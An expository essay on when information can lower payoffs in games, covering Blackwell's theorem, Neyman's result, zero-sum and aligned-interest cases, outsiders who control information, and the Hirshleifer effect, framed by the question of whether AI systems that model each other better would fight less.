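# Negative value of information in games, and whether AI systems that model each other better would fight less

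## Why information never hurts a lone decision-maker but can hurt a player in a game

The value of information is the difference between what someone can expect to gain by acting with it and by acting without it. The idea comes from decision theory and economics. Firms use it to decide how much to spend on a survey, and doctors use it to judge whether a test is worth ordering. Free information cannot have a negative value for a person whose result depends only on their own choice and on chance, but it can when the result also depends on other people's choices. Sometimes everyone ends up worse off for knowing more. This bears on the newer question of whether AI systems that can model one another accurately would fight less.

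### Games, signals and common knowledge

In game theory, a *game* is a situation in which several players each choose an action and each player's result depends on what all of them choose. A player's *payoff* is a number that represents how good the result is for that player. When chance plays a part, players compare expected payoffs, which are averages weighted by probability. A *strategy* is a plan that specifies an action for every circumstance in which the player might have to choose. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. An equilibrium need not be good for any of the players.

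Osborne and Rubinstein (2005), in *Bayesian Games*, add uncertainty to a game with a list of possible states of the world, a prior probability for each state, and a rule that fixes which signal each player receives in each state. A *signal* is whatever a player observes before choosing, such as a test result or a rumour. The player then rules out every state that could not have produced that signal and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The rule that assigns signals to players is the *information structure*. The relevant comparisons here are between games that have the same actions and payoffs and differ only in their information structure.

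A fact is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This is a much stronger condition than everyone knowing it, as an example from Osborne and Rubinstein shows. Two players can each attack or hold back, and an attack succeeds only if both attack and conditions are good. Only player 1 observes the conditions. When they are good, player 1's computer automatically sends a message to player 2's, which automatically confirms it. Each message has a small chance of being lost, and the computers keep confirming each other's messages until one is. If a failed attack loses a player more than a successful one gains, the only equilibrium is that nobody ever attacks, even after a dozen confirmations. A player 2 who has received nothing thinks conditions are probably bad and holds back. A player 1 whose first message brought no reply thinks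 it more likely than not that player 2 received nothing, and so holds back too. The same reasoning then applies in turn to every higher number of messages. Each player's choice therefore depends on what it thinks the other knows, including what the other knows about it.

### Deciding alone

Take a single decision-maker who chooses an action $a$, faces an unknown state $\theta$, and gets payoff $u(a,\theta)$. Before choosing, the decision-maker may see a signal $s$ from a source $\sigma$. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) measures the value of that source as

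$$V(\sigma) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}[u(a,\theta)\mid s]\Big] - \max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}[u(a,\theta)].$$

The left-hand term is the expected payoff of someone who sees the signal and then picks the best action, and the right-hand term is the expected payoff of someone who has to pick one action without seeing it.

$V(\sigma)$ cannot be negative, because the decision-maker can always ignore the signal. Let $a^*$ be the best action without the signal. After any signal $s$, the best available action has an expected payoff at least as high as that of $a^*$ given $s$. This inequality still holds when averaged over all possible signals, so the expected payoff with the signal is at least as high as the expected payoff of $a^*$.

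The value of information can also be zero. Suppose there are two equally likely states, the decision-maker earns 1 for naming the right one and 0 otherwise, and a signal points to the right state with probability $q$, where $q$ is above one half. Following the signal earns $q$ on average and guessing earns 1/2, so the signal is worth $q - 1/2$. With $q = 3/4$, that is 1/4. A second, independent signal of the same quality would change the decision-maker's beliefs but add nothing to the expected payoff. The two signals agree with probability 5/8, in which case they are right with probability 9/10. They disagree with probability 3/8, in which case the decision-maker can only guess. The expected payoff is $5/8 \times 9/10 + 3/8 \times 1/2 = 3/4$, the same as with one signal.

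The statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is better than another for everybody. The key notion is a *garbling*: a source $\sigma'$ is a garbling of $\sigma$ if someone who sees only the signals from $\sigma$ could reproduce $\sigma'$ by adding noise. In symbols, there are probabilities $\gamma(s' \mid s)$, which do not depend on the state, such that

$$\sigma'(s' \mid \theta) = \sum_{s} \gamma(s' \mid s)\, \sigma(s \mid \theta) \quad \text{for every } \theta.$$

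Seeing two test results and forgetting one of them is a garbling of seeing both. By Blackwell's theorem, $\sigma'$ is a garbling of $\sigma$ if and only if $V(\sigma) \geq V(\sigma')$ for every decision problem and every prior. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a third equivalent condition, which is that a decision-maker can achieve with the cleaner source every pattern of behaviour they could achieve with the noisier one. Early versions of the theorem covered only experiments with finitely many outcomes, and *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) removed that restriction.

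The "if" half is the surprising one. If $\sigma'$ is not a garbling of $\sigma$, then for some prior and some payoffs, a decision-maker would prefer $\sigma'$. Many pairs of sources therefore have no ranking that holds for everyone. For example, some people would be better off with a forecast of rain, and others with a forecast of train delays.

### The hidden premise

This argument assumes that nobody else acts differently because the decision-maker received the signal. For example, reading a weather forecast does not make rain more likely. In a game, however, other players respond to what they believe a player knows, so ignoring the information may not protect that player from being harmed by it.

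*Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) describes two complications that arise when there is more than one player. First, when any player's information changes, all the players react, either to the change itself or to each other's reactions. Second, a game may have several equilibria, and their number can change with the information, so there may be no single outcome before the change to compare with a single outcome after it. The example below avoids the second complication, as long as we discount threats that a player would not carry out, so the harm comes entirely from the other player's reaction.

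Player 2 decides whether to enter a joint venture. If player 2 stays out, both players get a payoff of 0. If player 2 enters, player 1 chooses between a safe action, which gives each of them a payoff of 2, and a bet on which of two equally likely states holds. Player 1 gets 3 if the bet is correct and −3 if it is wrong. Player 2 gets −4 in either case.

| What player 1 knows | What player 2 believes | What happens | Player 1 | Player 2 | Total |
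|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not the state | Player 1 does not know the state | Entry, safe action | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| The state | Player 1 does not know the state | Entry, correct bet | 3 | −4 | −1 |
| The state | Player 1 knows the state | Player 2 stays out | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An uninformed player 1 would win and lose the bet equally often, for an average of 0, and so prefers the safe 2. Player 2 can predict this and enters. An informed player 1 would take the bet, because it would always win 3. If player 2 does not suspect that player 1 knows the state, player 2 enters and loses 4. If player 2 does know, player 2 stays out to avoid that loss, and player 1 gets 0. Compared with being uninformed, player 1 therefore gains 1 by knowing the state secretly but loses 2 if player 2 is aware of it. Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, proved a general theorem that information does not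 hurt a player when the other players don't know the player has it.

Player 1 could ignore the state and play safe, but player 2 has no reason to count on it. Once player 2 has entered, the bet gives player 1 a higher payoff than the safe action, whatever player 1 promised earlier. The loss would disappear if player 1 could bind itself to the safe action before the entry decision, in a way that player 2 could see (game theorists call this *commitment*). Not knowing the state had the same effect without any binding promise. The online course Game Theory 101 teaches the same lesson, that ignorance can make a cooperative strategy credible and private information can remove that credibility.

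Suppose player 1's signal is right with probability $q$, and both players know this. Following the signal makes the bet worth $3q - 3(1-q) = 6q - 3$, which exceeds the safe 2 only when $q$ is above 5/6. Below 5/6, the signal changes nothing. Just above it, player 2 stays out and player 1's payoff falls from 2 to 0. So player 1 would rather have a signal that is right 80% of the time than one that is right 90% of the time. This reverses Blackwell's ranking, because the 80% signal is a garbling of the 90% one.

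Information can also hurt a player when both players choose at the same time. Osborne and Rubinstein ask their students to construct a game in which a player does better uninformed, and *Solution for Problem set 3* gives one with simultaneous choices. Player 1 knows which of two equally likely states holds. Player 2 has one all-round action and two specialised ones, each of which suits one state and gives player 2 nothing in the other. An uninformed player 2 takes the all-round action, player 1 responds with an action that relies on it, and both get 2. Once player 2 also learns the state, the specialised action that suits it is better for player 2 whatever player 1 does (3 instead of 2 if player 1 keeps the same action). But player 1 would then get 0 from that action, so player 1 switches to a cautious one that gives 1. Player 2 ends up with $3\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ can be any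 number between 0 and 1/2, so player 2 gets less than 1.5 and possibly almost nothing. Player 1, who has learned nothing new about the state, also does worse, getting 1 instead of 2.

### Where to expect the harm

In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, more information cannot hurt the player who gets it. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games and a Partial Converse* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2020) derives this for a broad class of such games, extending an earlier characterisation by Pęski for finite ones. The argument resembles the one for a lone decision-maker. In a zero-sum equilibrium, a player gets the most it can guarantee itself against an opponent trying to minimise its payoff. Extra information gives the player more strategies and removes none, so the guarantee cannot shrink.

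At the other extreme, players have aligned interests. *Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) identifies a class of games in which every player benefits from more information. Roughly, the condition is that the better-informed game has a single payoff profile that is best for everyone.

That leaves games of mixed motives, in which players can gain together but can also take from each other, as the place to look for harm from information. These include the entry game and any dispute that could end either in a settlement or in a fight that uses up part of what they are fighting over.

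More information can't hurt a player in a zero-sum game if "more information" has Blackwell's meaning, so that the worse signal is a garbling of the better one. Bertschinger and colleagues prove that in almost every game, zero-sum games included, some small change to a signal gives a player more information and a lower payoff, but they measure the amount of information by a single number, such as mutual information (how far a signal shifts the probabilities, on average). On that measure, a signal can gain a lot of detail about something useless, lose a little about something that matters, and still count as more informative overall. Bertschinger and colleagues note that Radner and Stiglitz rejected such measures in economics because the measures allow information to have negative value even for someone deciding alone.

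### Four different questions

"Information can hurt" might be an answer to any of these:

- Does the information lower the payoff of the player who receives it?
- Does it leave that player with less than a worse-informed rival?
- Does it lower total welfare, i.e. the sum of everyone's payoffs?
- Does it lead to more fighting?

Information can help the player who receives it while lowering the players' total payoff. In the entry game, secret knowledge of the state raises player 1's payoff from 2 to 3 but cuts the total from 4 to −1.

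A player can also gain from what it knows and still do worse than a rival. Awaya and Krishna (2020), in *On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty*, study two players who each decide whether to invest in a project of uncertain quality. If both invest, each earns the quality $x$; a player who invests alone earns $x - 1$; a player who stays out earns 0. In a simple version, $x$ is equally likely to be −1, 2 or a middle value between 1/2 and 1, such as 3/4. Player 1 knows $x$ exactly. Player 2 sees only a signal, which is "bad" when $x$ is −1, "good" when $x$ is 2, and equally likely to be either when $x$ is 3/4. In the only equilibrium, player 2 invests on "good", and player 1 invests unless $x$ is −1. When $x$ is 3/4, player 1 sometimes invests alone and loses 1/4, while player 2 never invests alone. On average, player 1 earns 3/4 and player 2 earns about 0.79.

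Player 1 knows everything about the project but, in the one state where player 2's action matters, has only even odds of predicting it. Player 1 is still better off with the information. With no information about $x$, and with player 2 aware of that, player 1 would invest every time and average only 1/12. The information is worth 2/3 to player 1, who still finishes behind player 2. Awaya and Krishna say explicitly that their result compares the two players and is not a case of negative value of information. The ranking also depends on the numbers. In their general model, which has a continuous range of qualities, it reverses when the threshold at which player 2's signal changes from bad to good is below 1/2.

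Information can lower total welfare even when all players receive it equally. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel retell a card game from Bassan and colleagues. Player 1 guesses aloud whether a card is red or black, and then player 2 guesses. If the guesses match, each player gets \$2. If they differ, the player who is right gets \$6 and the other gets nothing. When neither has seen the card, player 2 does best to name the opposite colour, and each gets \$3 on average. When both have seen it, both name the true colour and each gets \$2. The best-known result of this kind is Hirshleifer's from 1971, which Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz (2003) summarise as showing that better public information can leave traders who share risks worse off.

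None of these losses involves a fight, and in the entry game with an openly informed player 1, the parties never meet. Osborne and Rubinstein's lecture notes contain a small model of a dispute in which information helps instead. Two players can each fight or yield. Player 2 knows whether it is strong or weak, but player 1 does not. A player who fights while the other yields gets 1, and yielding always gets 0. If both fight, the stronger one gets 1 and the weaker one gets −1. Suppose player 2 is strong with probability 1/4. Player 1 then fights, because player 2 is probably weak. A weak player 2 yields and a strong one fights back, so a quarter of disputes end in a fight. Now suppose player 1 learns player 2's strength, and this is common knowledge. Player 1 yields to a strong opponent and a weak opponent yields to player 1, so they never fight. Player 1's expected payoff rises from 1/2 to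 3/4, and player 2's stays at 1/4.

The claim about AI systems is that those which model each other more accurately, meaning they better predict each other's payoffs, beliefs or actions, would end up in less *costly conflict*. They would less often destroy or spend resources that a settlement would have saved, or would lose less when they did. The dispute model is a simple example of this claim. The entry game does not refute it, since a player who stays away is not fighting, however much both sides lose. In a counterexample, better prediction would have to set off a fight that ignorance would have prevented, or make a fight more destructive. Much may also depend on what the systems learn about each other, whether one or both of them learn it, and whether each knows how well the other can predict it.

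## Being informed and being known to be informed

When a player openly receives information, it knows more, and the other players know that it knows more. The usual way to value the information is to solve one game in which the player has it and another in which the player lacks it, then take the difference in the player's payoff. Neyman objected that this compares two different games and so mixes the effects of the two changes. He put both situations inside one larger game and proved that if only one player's information improves in that game, that player cannot be worse off in equilibrium.

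### One game instead of two

We can illustrate the difference by adding specific payoffs to the simultaneous-move game from the previous section, in which player 2 has an all-round action and two specialised ones. Each cell lists player 1's payoff first, then player 2's.

| | All-round action | Specialised action that suits the state | Specialised action that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 relies on player 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |
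| Player 1 is cautious | 1, 2/3 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

We call this the reliance game. An uninformed player 2 takes the all-round action, because guessing which specialised action suits the state works only half the time. If player 1 relies on player 2, guessing earns 1.5 on average, compared with 2 for the all-round action. If player 1 is cautious, the averages are 1/2 and 2/3. An informed player 2 always takes the specialised action that suits the state.

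Liu's *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games* solves three versions of a game. In equilibrium, player 2 gets 2 when nobody knows the state, 1 when player 2 openly knows it, and 3 when player 2 knows it but player 1 believes she doesn't. So knowing the state is worth −1 to player 2 if player 1 is aware that she knows it, and +1 if player 1 believes she doesn't.

In Liu's third version player 1 is mistaken. A compound game of the kind Neyman had in mind needs only that player 1 is unsure. One can build it for the reliance game like this:

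1. Chance picks the state. Separately, chance lets player 2 see the state with probability $p$, and both players know $p$.
2. Player 2 sees the state or sees nothing. Player 1 sees neither the state nor what player 2 saw.
3. Both players choose. Player 1 cannot tell an informed player 2 from an uninformed one, so it uses the same strategy against both.
4. The comparison is then between what an informed player 2 and an uninformed player 2 can expect in the same equilibrium.

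The informed player 2 can copy whatever the uninformed one does, and player 1 will not react, because player 1 does not know which of them it faces. Write $\tau$ for player 1's equilibrium strategy, $u_2$ for player 2's payoff and $s$ for what player 2 sees. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}[u_2(a,\tau,\theta)\mid s]\Big] \;\geq\; \max_{a}\, \mathbb{E}[u_2(a,\tau,\theta)].$$

This is the inequality for a lone decision-maker again, with player 1's strategy as one more fixed feature of the surroundings.

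In the reliance game, player 1 expects a payoff of $2(1-p)$ from relying on player 2 and a payoff of 1 from caution. It therefore relies on player 2 when $p$ is below 1/2 and is cautious when $p$ is above 1/2.

| Chance that player 2 is informed | Player 1 | Uninformed player 2 gets | Informed player 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | Relies on player 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Above 1/2 | Is cautious | 2/3 | 1 |

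Within each row, knowing the state helps player 2. The usual comparison is between the 2 in the top row (where $p = 0$) and the 1 in the bottom row (where $p = 1$), which implies that the information lowers player 2's payoff by 1. The compound game separates this change into a decrease of 4/3 from player 1's caution and an increase of 1/3 from knowing the state.

### What the theorem leaves standing

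Neyman's result holds $p$ fixed, but much of player 2's loss comes from changes in $p$. Before chance moves, player 2 expects $2 + p$ when $p$ is below 1/2 and $(2 + p)/3$ when it is above. As $p$ passes 1/2, player 2's expected payoff drops from about 2.5 to about 0.83. Player 2 would give up a good deal of payoff to make player 1 think it less likely that player 2 knows the state.

Rivals often find out who is informed. A firm that hires a geologist before bidding for a mine, or a state that launches a satellite, will find it hard to hide. Even if player 1 sees nothing, it can infer what player 2 has done. Suppose player 2 can learn the state for free and in secret. Learning it benefits player 2 whatever player 1 does, so player 2 will always learn it. Player 1 can work this out and is cautious, and player 2 ends up with 1, just as if it had learned the state in public. So player 2 needs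 a way to show that it does *not* know the state, and being able to hide what it knows isn't enough. For example, if learning the state cost more than 1, player 2 would never buy the information, player 1 would know this, and both would get 2.

Extra options can hurt a player in a similar way. An informed player can make its action depend on what it has seen, so it has more strategies than an uninformed one. Gossner (2010) proves the converse in *Ability and knowledge*: whenever some players have more strategies in one game than in another, the two games can be rewritten so that the only difference is that those players know more in the first. A general who burns the bridges behind an army and a negotiator who declines to read a report may therefore both be giving up strategies that would have made the other side act differently.

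Neyman's inequality also assumes that players average over known probabilities. Liu studies *ambiguity*, where a player has only a range of probabilities and judges each action by its lowest expected payoff within that range. New information can then widen the range whatever it turns out to be, which is called *dilation*. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and a second coin whose chance of heads could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. If you learn only that the two coins match, the chance that the fair coin shows heads changes from 1/2 to the second coin's chance of heads, which could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. Learning that they differ leaves you with the same range. In Liu's example, dilation makes a player prefer less information even though its opponent doesn't know that it received any, so the loss doesn't depend on the opponent's reaction.

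### Opposed interests

As the previous section explained, information that only one player receives in a zero-sum game cannot hurt that player, even if the rival knows the player has it. Information that both players receive can still hurt one of them, as Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003) show with a small example in *What restrictions do Bayesian games impose on the value of information?*

Player 1 picks Top or Bottom, and player 2 picks Left or Right. Player 1 wins a point from player 2 if they play Top and Left in either of the two states, or Bottom and Right in state 2. Every other outcome gives 0. If the states are equally likely, player 1's expected winnings are the following (Lehrer and Rosenberg do not work out the case in which only player 2 knows the state, but the same method gives it).

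| | Player 2 does not know the state | Player 2 knows the state |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 does not know the state | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Player 1 knows the state | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Player 1's payoff never falls from the top to the bottom of a column, so learning the state never hurts player 1 if what player 2 knows stays the same. But a public announcement informs both players, which moves them from the top left cell to the bottom right and lowers player 1's payoff from 1/3 to 1/4. All of this loss comes from player 2 learning the state.

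Lehrer and Rosenberg prove that these are close to the only regularities. When only one player receives information, its payoff can follow any pattern as the information gets finer, so long as the payoff never falls. When both receive the same information, a player's payoff can rise and fall repeatedly. The only restriction is that it must be a sum of separate contributions, one for each set of states that the players cannot tell apart. *Evaluating Information in Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information on Both Sides* shows that each player also still gains from knowing more when both have private information.

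A player who meets the same opponent repeatedly has a further problem, because using information reveals it to the opponent. Jacquemet and Koessler (2011), in *Using or Hiding Private Information?*, tested how well 158 participants in Strasbourg handled this. In their main game, one of two states was drawn at random, and only player 1 was told which. Player 1 then chose Top or Bottom, and player 2 chose Left or Right. Player 1 won 10 points if the choices were Top and Left in state 1, or Bottom and Right in state 2. Otherwise, player 2 won the 10 points.

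If they play once, player 1 should use its information, which earns 5 points on average. If they play five rounds in the same state, using the information every time earns player 1 an average of only 1 point per round, because player 2 sees Top or Bottom in the first round, infers the state, and wins every round after that. Ignoring the information and picking Top or Bottom at random earns an average of 2.5. Ignoring it until the last round and using it then earns an average of 3.

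Aumann and Maschler worked out in the 1960s how much information a player should reveal over a very long run of rounds. Let $q$ be the probability of state 1, and let $u(q)$ be what player 1 can guarantee if it ignores what it knows. The long-run average is then

$$\lim_{n\to\infty} v_n(q) = \operatorname{cav} u(q),$$

where $v_n(q)$ is player 1's average over $n$ rounds and $\operatorname{cav} u$ is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below $u$. The reason is that player 1 can leak information in a controlled way, which splits player 2's belief into several possible beliefs that average back to $q$. In the game above, $u(q) = 10q(1-q)$, which is already concave, so leaking gains nothing and player 1 should hide what it knows.

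Jacquemet and Koessler also tested two other games. In the first, player 1 should reveal everything, which earns 4 points in the long run, compared with 2.5 for hiding. In the second, player 1 should reveal part of what it knows. Hiding everything earns 3 points in this game, and revealing everything also earns close to 3 over many rounds. Player 1 can earn 4.5 by choosing one action at the start and repeating it in every round, if it chooses the action that suits the state with probability 3/4 and the other action with probability 1/4. Player 2 is then never more than 75% sure of the state.

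Each pair of participants played 20 games together, four of each length from one to five rounds. The following are the average points per round in the game where hiding is best, including those for a control group in which neither player knew the state.

| Rounds | Theory, player 1 informed | Earned, player 1 informed | Earned, neither player informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.00 | 4.62 | 2.19 |
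| 2 | 3.75 | 3.14 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 3.53 | 2.85 |
| 4 | 3.21 | 3.09 | 2.47 |
| 5 | 3.07 | 2.65 | 2.10 |

Informed players used their information too much, and their opponents' choices tracked the state more closely than they should have. Even so, informed players in five-round games earned 0.55 more than the control group. An earlier experiment by Feltovich had found the same overuse in the two-round version, which suggested that people might do worse with the information than without it in longer games. The informed players earned only 0.15 more than the 2.5 that theory gives an uninformed player, a difference that could easily be chance. Information was clearly worth more in the other two games, which had only one session each.

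People who could not fully ignore their information still did not lose by having it. I would not extend this result to games of mixed motives. In the reliance game, player 2 can't undo the harm by hiding what it knows, because player 1 has already become cautious.

### Aligned interests

Information is also safe, in a weaker sense, when the players agree on what is best. Bassan and colleagues consider games in which the players, given the finer information, could reach a payoff profile $u$ that is at least as good for every player as any other they could reach. They prove that $u$ is then an equilibrium payoff profile, and that no equilibrium under coarser information gives any player more than $u$ does.

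Both parts follow from the definition. If a player deviates from the plan that yields $u$, the result is another reachable profile, and no reachable profile gives that player more than $u$ does. Players can do anything with finer information that they can do with coarser information, so any payoffs they get with the coarser information were already reachable, and $u$ gives every player at least as much. A lone decision-maker is the special case with one player.

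The result guarantees that a good equilibrium exists, but not that the players will reach it. Two people who would both gain from investing together may each stay out because each expects the other to.

Bassan and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For any set of payoff profiles with flat sides, such as a polygon in the two-player case, in which no single profile is best for everyone, there is a game with those possible payoffs (counting averages) in which some player strictly prefers an equilibrium under coarser information to every equilibrium under the finer information. So when players disagree about which outcome is best, the range of possible payoffs alone can't rule out harm from information. The converse is partial because information may do no harm in other games with the same payoffs. Zero-sum games fit the pattern, since the players disagree completely about what is best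 and Lehrer and Rosenberg's public announcement hurts player 1.

Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel report that Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya extended Blackwell's ranking of information sources to teams whose members all receive the same payoff. The details depend on how much correlation is allowed between the members' private signals, since teammates can use correlated signals to coordinate.

Learning more can also be safe when players' interests are neither fully aligned nor fully opposed. *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?* (2020) studies a receiver who investigates a question before hearing from a better-informed sender with its own interests. The investigation could backfire by changing what the sender is willing to reveal. The paper proves that it never lowers the receiver's expected payoff when there are only two states, or when there are three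 states and the receiver has two actions. In these cases, the receiver's payoff is a convex function of its starting belief. Any investigation splits that belief into several that average back to it, so the receiver's average payoff across them is at least its payoff without investigating.

### Knowing the world and knowing the rival

Awaya and Krishna describe an investment game in which the fully informed player 1 earns less than player 2 (3/4 against about 0.79). They explain this by distinguishing *fundamental uncertainty*, about the state of the world, from *strategic uncertainty*, about what the other player will do.

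Player 2 has plenty of fundamental uncertainty, but it can decide without predicting player 1. After a "bad" signal, the quality is −1 with probability 2/3 and 3/4 with probability 1/3. Even if player 1 were sure to invest when the quality is 3/4, player 2 would lose an average of 5/12 by investing, so it stays out. After a "good" signal, the quality is 2 with probability 2/3, in which case player 1 will certainly invest. Even if player 1 stayed out otherwise, player 2 would earn an average of 5/4 by investing, so it invests.

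Player 1, by contrast, needs a prediction when the quality is 3/4, and has only a 50% chance of being right. It invests anyway, because the average of 3/4 and −1/4 is positive.

If player 1 could also see player 2's signal, it would stay out whenever player 2 was about to, avoid the occasional loss of 1/4, and earn about 0.79, the same as player 2. Player 2's behaviour and payoff would not change. So the shortfall comes entirely from what player 1 doesn't know about player 2.

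As the previous section showed, player 1 would do even worse without its knowledge of the project, so this is not a negative value of information. In the version with a continuous range of qualities, player 2 does better than player 1 only if player 2's signal switches sharply from bad to good. In one worked example, the switch happens around a quality of 0.75, and player 2 does better when the standard deviation that governs the switch is below 0.2.

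The same game shows why a piece of information may not have a single value. Suppose a public report reveals the exact quality to both players. When it is −1 they stay out, and when it is 2 they invest. When it is 3/4, there are two equilibria in which neither player randomises. Either both invest and get 3/4 each, or both stay out and get nothing. Each player averages about 0.92 over the three qualities if they invest at 3/4, and about 0.67 if they stay out. Compared with the original game, the report is worth either about +0.17 or about −0.08 to player 1, and either +0.125 or −0.125 to player 2. The two cases differ only in what the players expect of each other.

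Bertschinger and colleagues deal with this by choosing one equilibrium and following it as the information changes slightly. Let $\theta$ be the list of numbers that describe how noisy the signals are, $V(\theta)$ a player's expected payoff in the chosen equilibrium, and $f(\theta)$ the amount of information. For a small change $\delta\theta$, they define the marginal value of information as

$$\frac{\langle \nabla V, \delta\theta\rangle}{\langle \nabla f, \delta\theta\rangle},$$

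which is the change in payoff per unit change in information. This gives a definite number, but only for the equilibrium one has chosen, and only while that equilibrium survives. In the compound version of the reliance game, the equilibrium in which player 1 relies on player 2 vanishes when $p$ passes 1/2, and that is where player 2 loses most.

### Outsiders who choose what the players learn

So far, chance or the players themselves have determined who knows what. *On the value of information in a strategic conflict* (Kamien, Tauman and Zamir, 1990) considers an outsider, the *maven*, who knows something relevant to a game but does not play in it. The maven changes which game the players are in by choosing what to tell them. The *inducible set* contains every outcome that the maven can make the only equilibrium of the resulting game. Uniqueness is required because a maven who leaves the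 players with two equilibria can't count on getting the one it wants. The paper characterises this set for two-player zero-sum games and derives a formula for what the information is worth to the maven.

The reliance game illustrates this power. The only equilibrium gives each player 2 if the maven stays silent and 1 if the maven announces the state to everyone. A maven who could credibly threaten to announce it could charge each player up to 1 for keeping quiet.

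In Lehrer and Rosenberg's example, player 1 gains 1/6 from being the only one the maven tells about the state, compared with nobody knowing it. But if the maven will otherwise tell player 2, player 1's payoff before paying the maven is 1/2 with the information and 1/4 without it, so player 1 would pay up to 1/4. A seller can therefore charge more for information when the buyer fears that a rival will otherwise buy it.

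*Comparison of Oracles* (Lagziel, Lehrer and Wang, 2025) compares the power of outsiders, called oracles, who make public announcements to players who already have some private information. One oracle dominates another if, for every game and every announcement rule the second could use, the first has a rule that produces the same set of equilibrium outcomes. A larger set is not enough, because the extra equilibria might include bad ones and the oracle cannot choose among them.

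In their example, two rock bands each decide whether to play in a city today or tomorrow. A storm will hit on one of the two days. If both bands know which, both play on the dry day and earn \$1 million each. If only band 1 knows, and both bands are aware of this, band 2 has to guess. Band 1 then averages \$1.8 million and band 2 averages \$450,000. The bands' combined profit is higher when only band 1 knows (\$2.25 million against \$2 million), because they sometimes play on different days and don't split the crowd.

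A public forecast can produce this unequal outcome because the bands start with different private clues. There are four equally likely states, two for each day of the storm. Band 2 already knows the day in two of the states but not in the other two, and band 1 never knows it without help. A forecaster can announce only whether the true state is one in which band 2 knows the day. Band 1 can then combine the announcement with its own clue to work out the day every time, while band 2 learns nothing new. In the two states where band 2 doesn't already know the day, only band 1 ends up knowing it.

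A second forecaster knows only the day of the storm, so it can either announce the day or say nothing. The first forecaster can reproduce the effects of both, and can also inform band 1 alone, so it dominates the second. Lagziel and colleagues prove that, when announcements are not random, one forecaster dominates another exactly when it can reproduce whatever beliefs the other can produce in all the players at once, given what each player knew beforehand. If the forecasters may also randomise, neither dominates the other in the concert example, because the dominant one would have to distinguish every pair of states that the other can, and each can distinguish a pair that the other cannot.

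## The Hirshleifer effect and other losses from public information

The forecaster in the concert example does harm by informing only one band. News that reaches everyone equally can also do harm, as in the card game. The clearest case is insurance. People can insure each other against a risk only while they don't know how it will turn out, so an early announcement can leave all of them worse off. Economists call this the *Hirshleifer effect*.

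### Private gain and social gain

In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) compared the value of information to a person who alone has it with its value to a community that receives it together. He started with *foreknowledge*, which is early knowledge of something everyone will eventually learn, such as next year's weather.

In Hirshleifer's example, everyone is identical. Each person has 100 units of corn now and will have 200 next year if the year is good (probability 0.6) or 80 if it is bad (probability 0.4). Utility is the logarithm of this year's consumption plus the logarithm of next year's. People can trade two kinds of claims on next year's corn. One pays a unit only if the year is good, and its price is 0.3 units of present corn. The other pays a unit only if the year is bad, and its price is 0.5. Nobody wants to trade at these prices.

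| Who learns in advance what kind of year it will be | Expected utility of that person |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 9.54 |
| One person, who rearranges their own consumption | 10.21 |
| One person, who also speculates on prices | 10.88 |
| Everyone | 9.54 |

Someone who secretly knows that the year will be good can sell their now worthless claim to 80 units in a bad year for 40 units of present corn, which buys another 133 units for the good year. A speculator can gain more by putting everything into good-year claims and then publicising the news, which raises the price of those claims from 0.3 to 0.5 units of present corn. But if everyone hears the news at once, nobody will buy the bad-year claims. Prices change, no one trades, and everyone eats what they would have eaten anyway.

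The lone informed person's gain therefore comes entirely from the others. The information adds no corn, yet people would spend resources to get it first. Differences of opinion make this worse. Hirshleifer imagines a horse race that costs \$100 to run, even though knowing which horse is fastest is worth only \$5 to society. If each of several owners is convinced that their own horse will win and expects to make \$90 by betting on it, they will share the cost and run the race.

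### A trade that disappears

Public news has no value in the corn example because everyone starts with the same claims and has no reason to trade. It can have negative value when people face different risks.

Suppose that one of two people will receive 100 and the other 0, with equal chances, and that each person's utility is the square root of what they end up with. If they agree beforehand to share, each is certain to get 50, which gives a utility of $\sqrt{50} \approx 7.07$. If the winner is announced before they can agree, the winner has no reason to share, so each person's expected utility before the announcement is only 5, the average of 10 and 0. A certain 25 would also give a utility of 5, so each would give up as much as half of their 50 to delay the announcement until they had agreed to share. Hirshleifer similarly concluded that traders who dislike risk would pay a knowledgeable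 outsider to keep quiet until they had traded.

The announcement can do damage even if it might be wrong. Suppose it names the right winner with probability $q$, and the two can still insure each other afterwards at fair odds. The person it names can then exchange a claim worth $100q$ on average for a certain $100q$, while the other gets $100(1-q)$.

| Chance that the announcement is right | Person named gets | Other person gets | Expected utility before the announcement |
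|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 7.07 |
| 75% | 75 | 25 | 6.83 |
| 90% | 90 | 10 | 6.32 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 5.00 |

More accurate news makes both people worse off, which reverses Blackwell's ranking. Their only loss is a trade that would have benefited both. They hear the same news at the same time, neither is misled, and they still have 100 between them.

The announcement does no harm if it comes after they have agreed to share. Hirshleifer thought this case was more realistic for markets, since people trade all the time. He expected overspending on information to be a bigger problem than aversion to public news.

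### When everyone loses, and when they don't

Schlee (2001) shows in *The value of information in efficient risk-sharing arrangements* that better information makes everyone worse off if people share risks in competitive markets and the economy has a *representative agent*. An economy has a representative agent if its total demand for consumption in each state is the same as that of a single hypothetical person who owned all its wealth.

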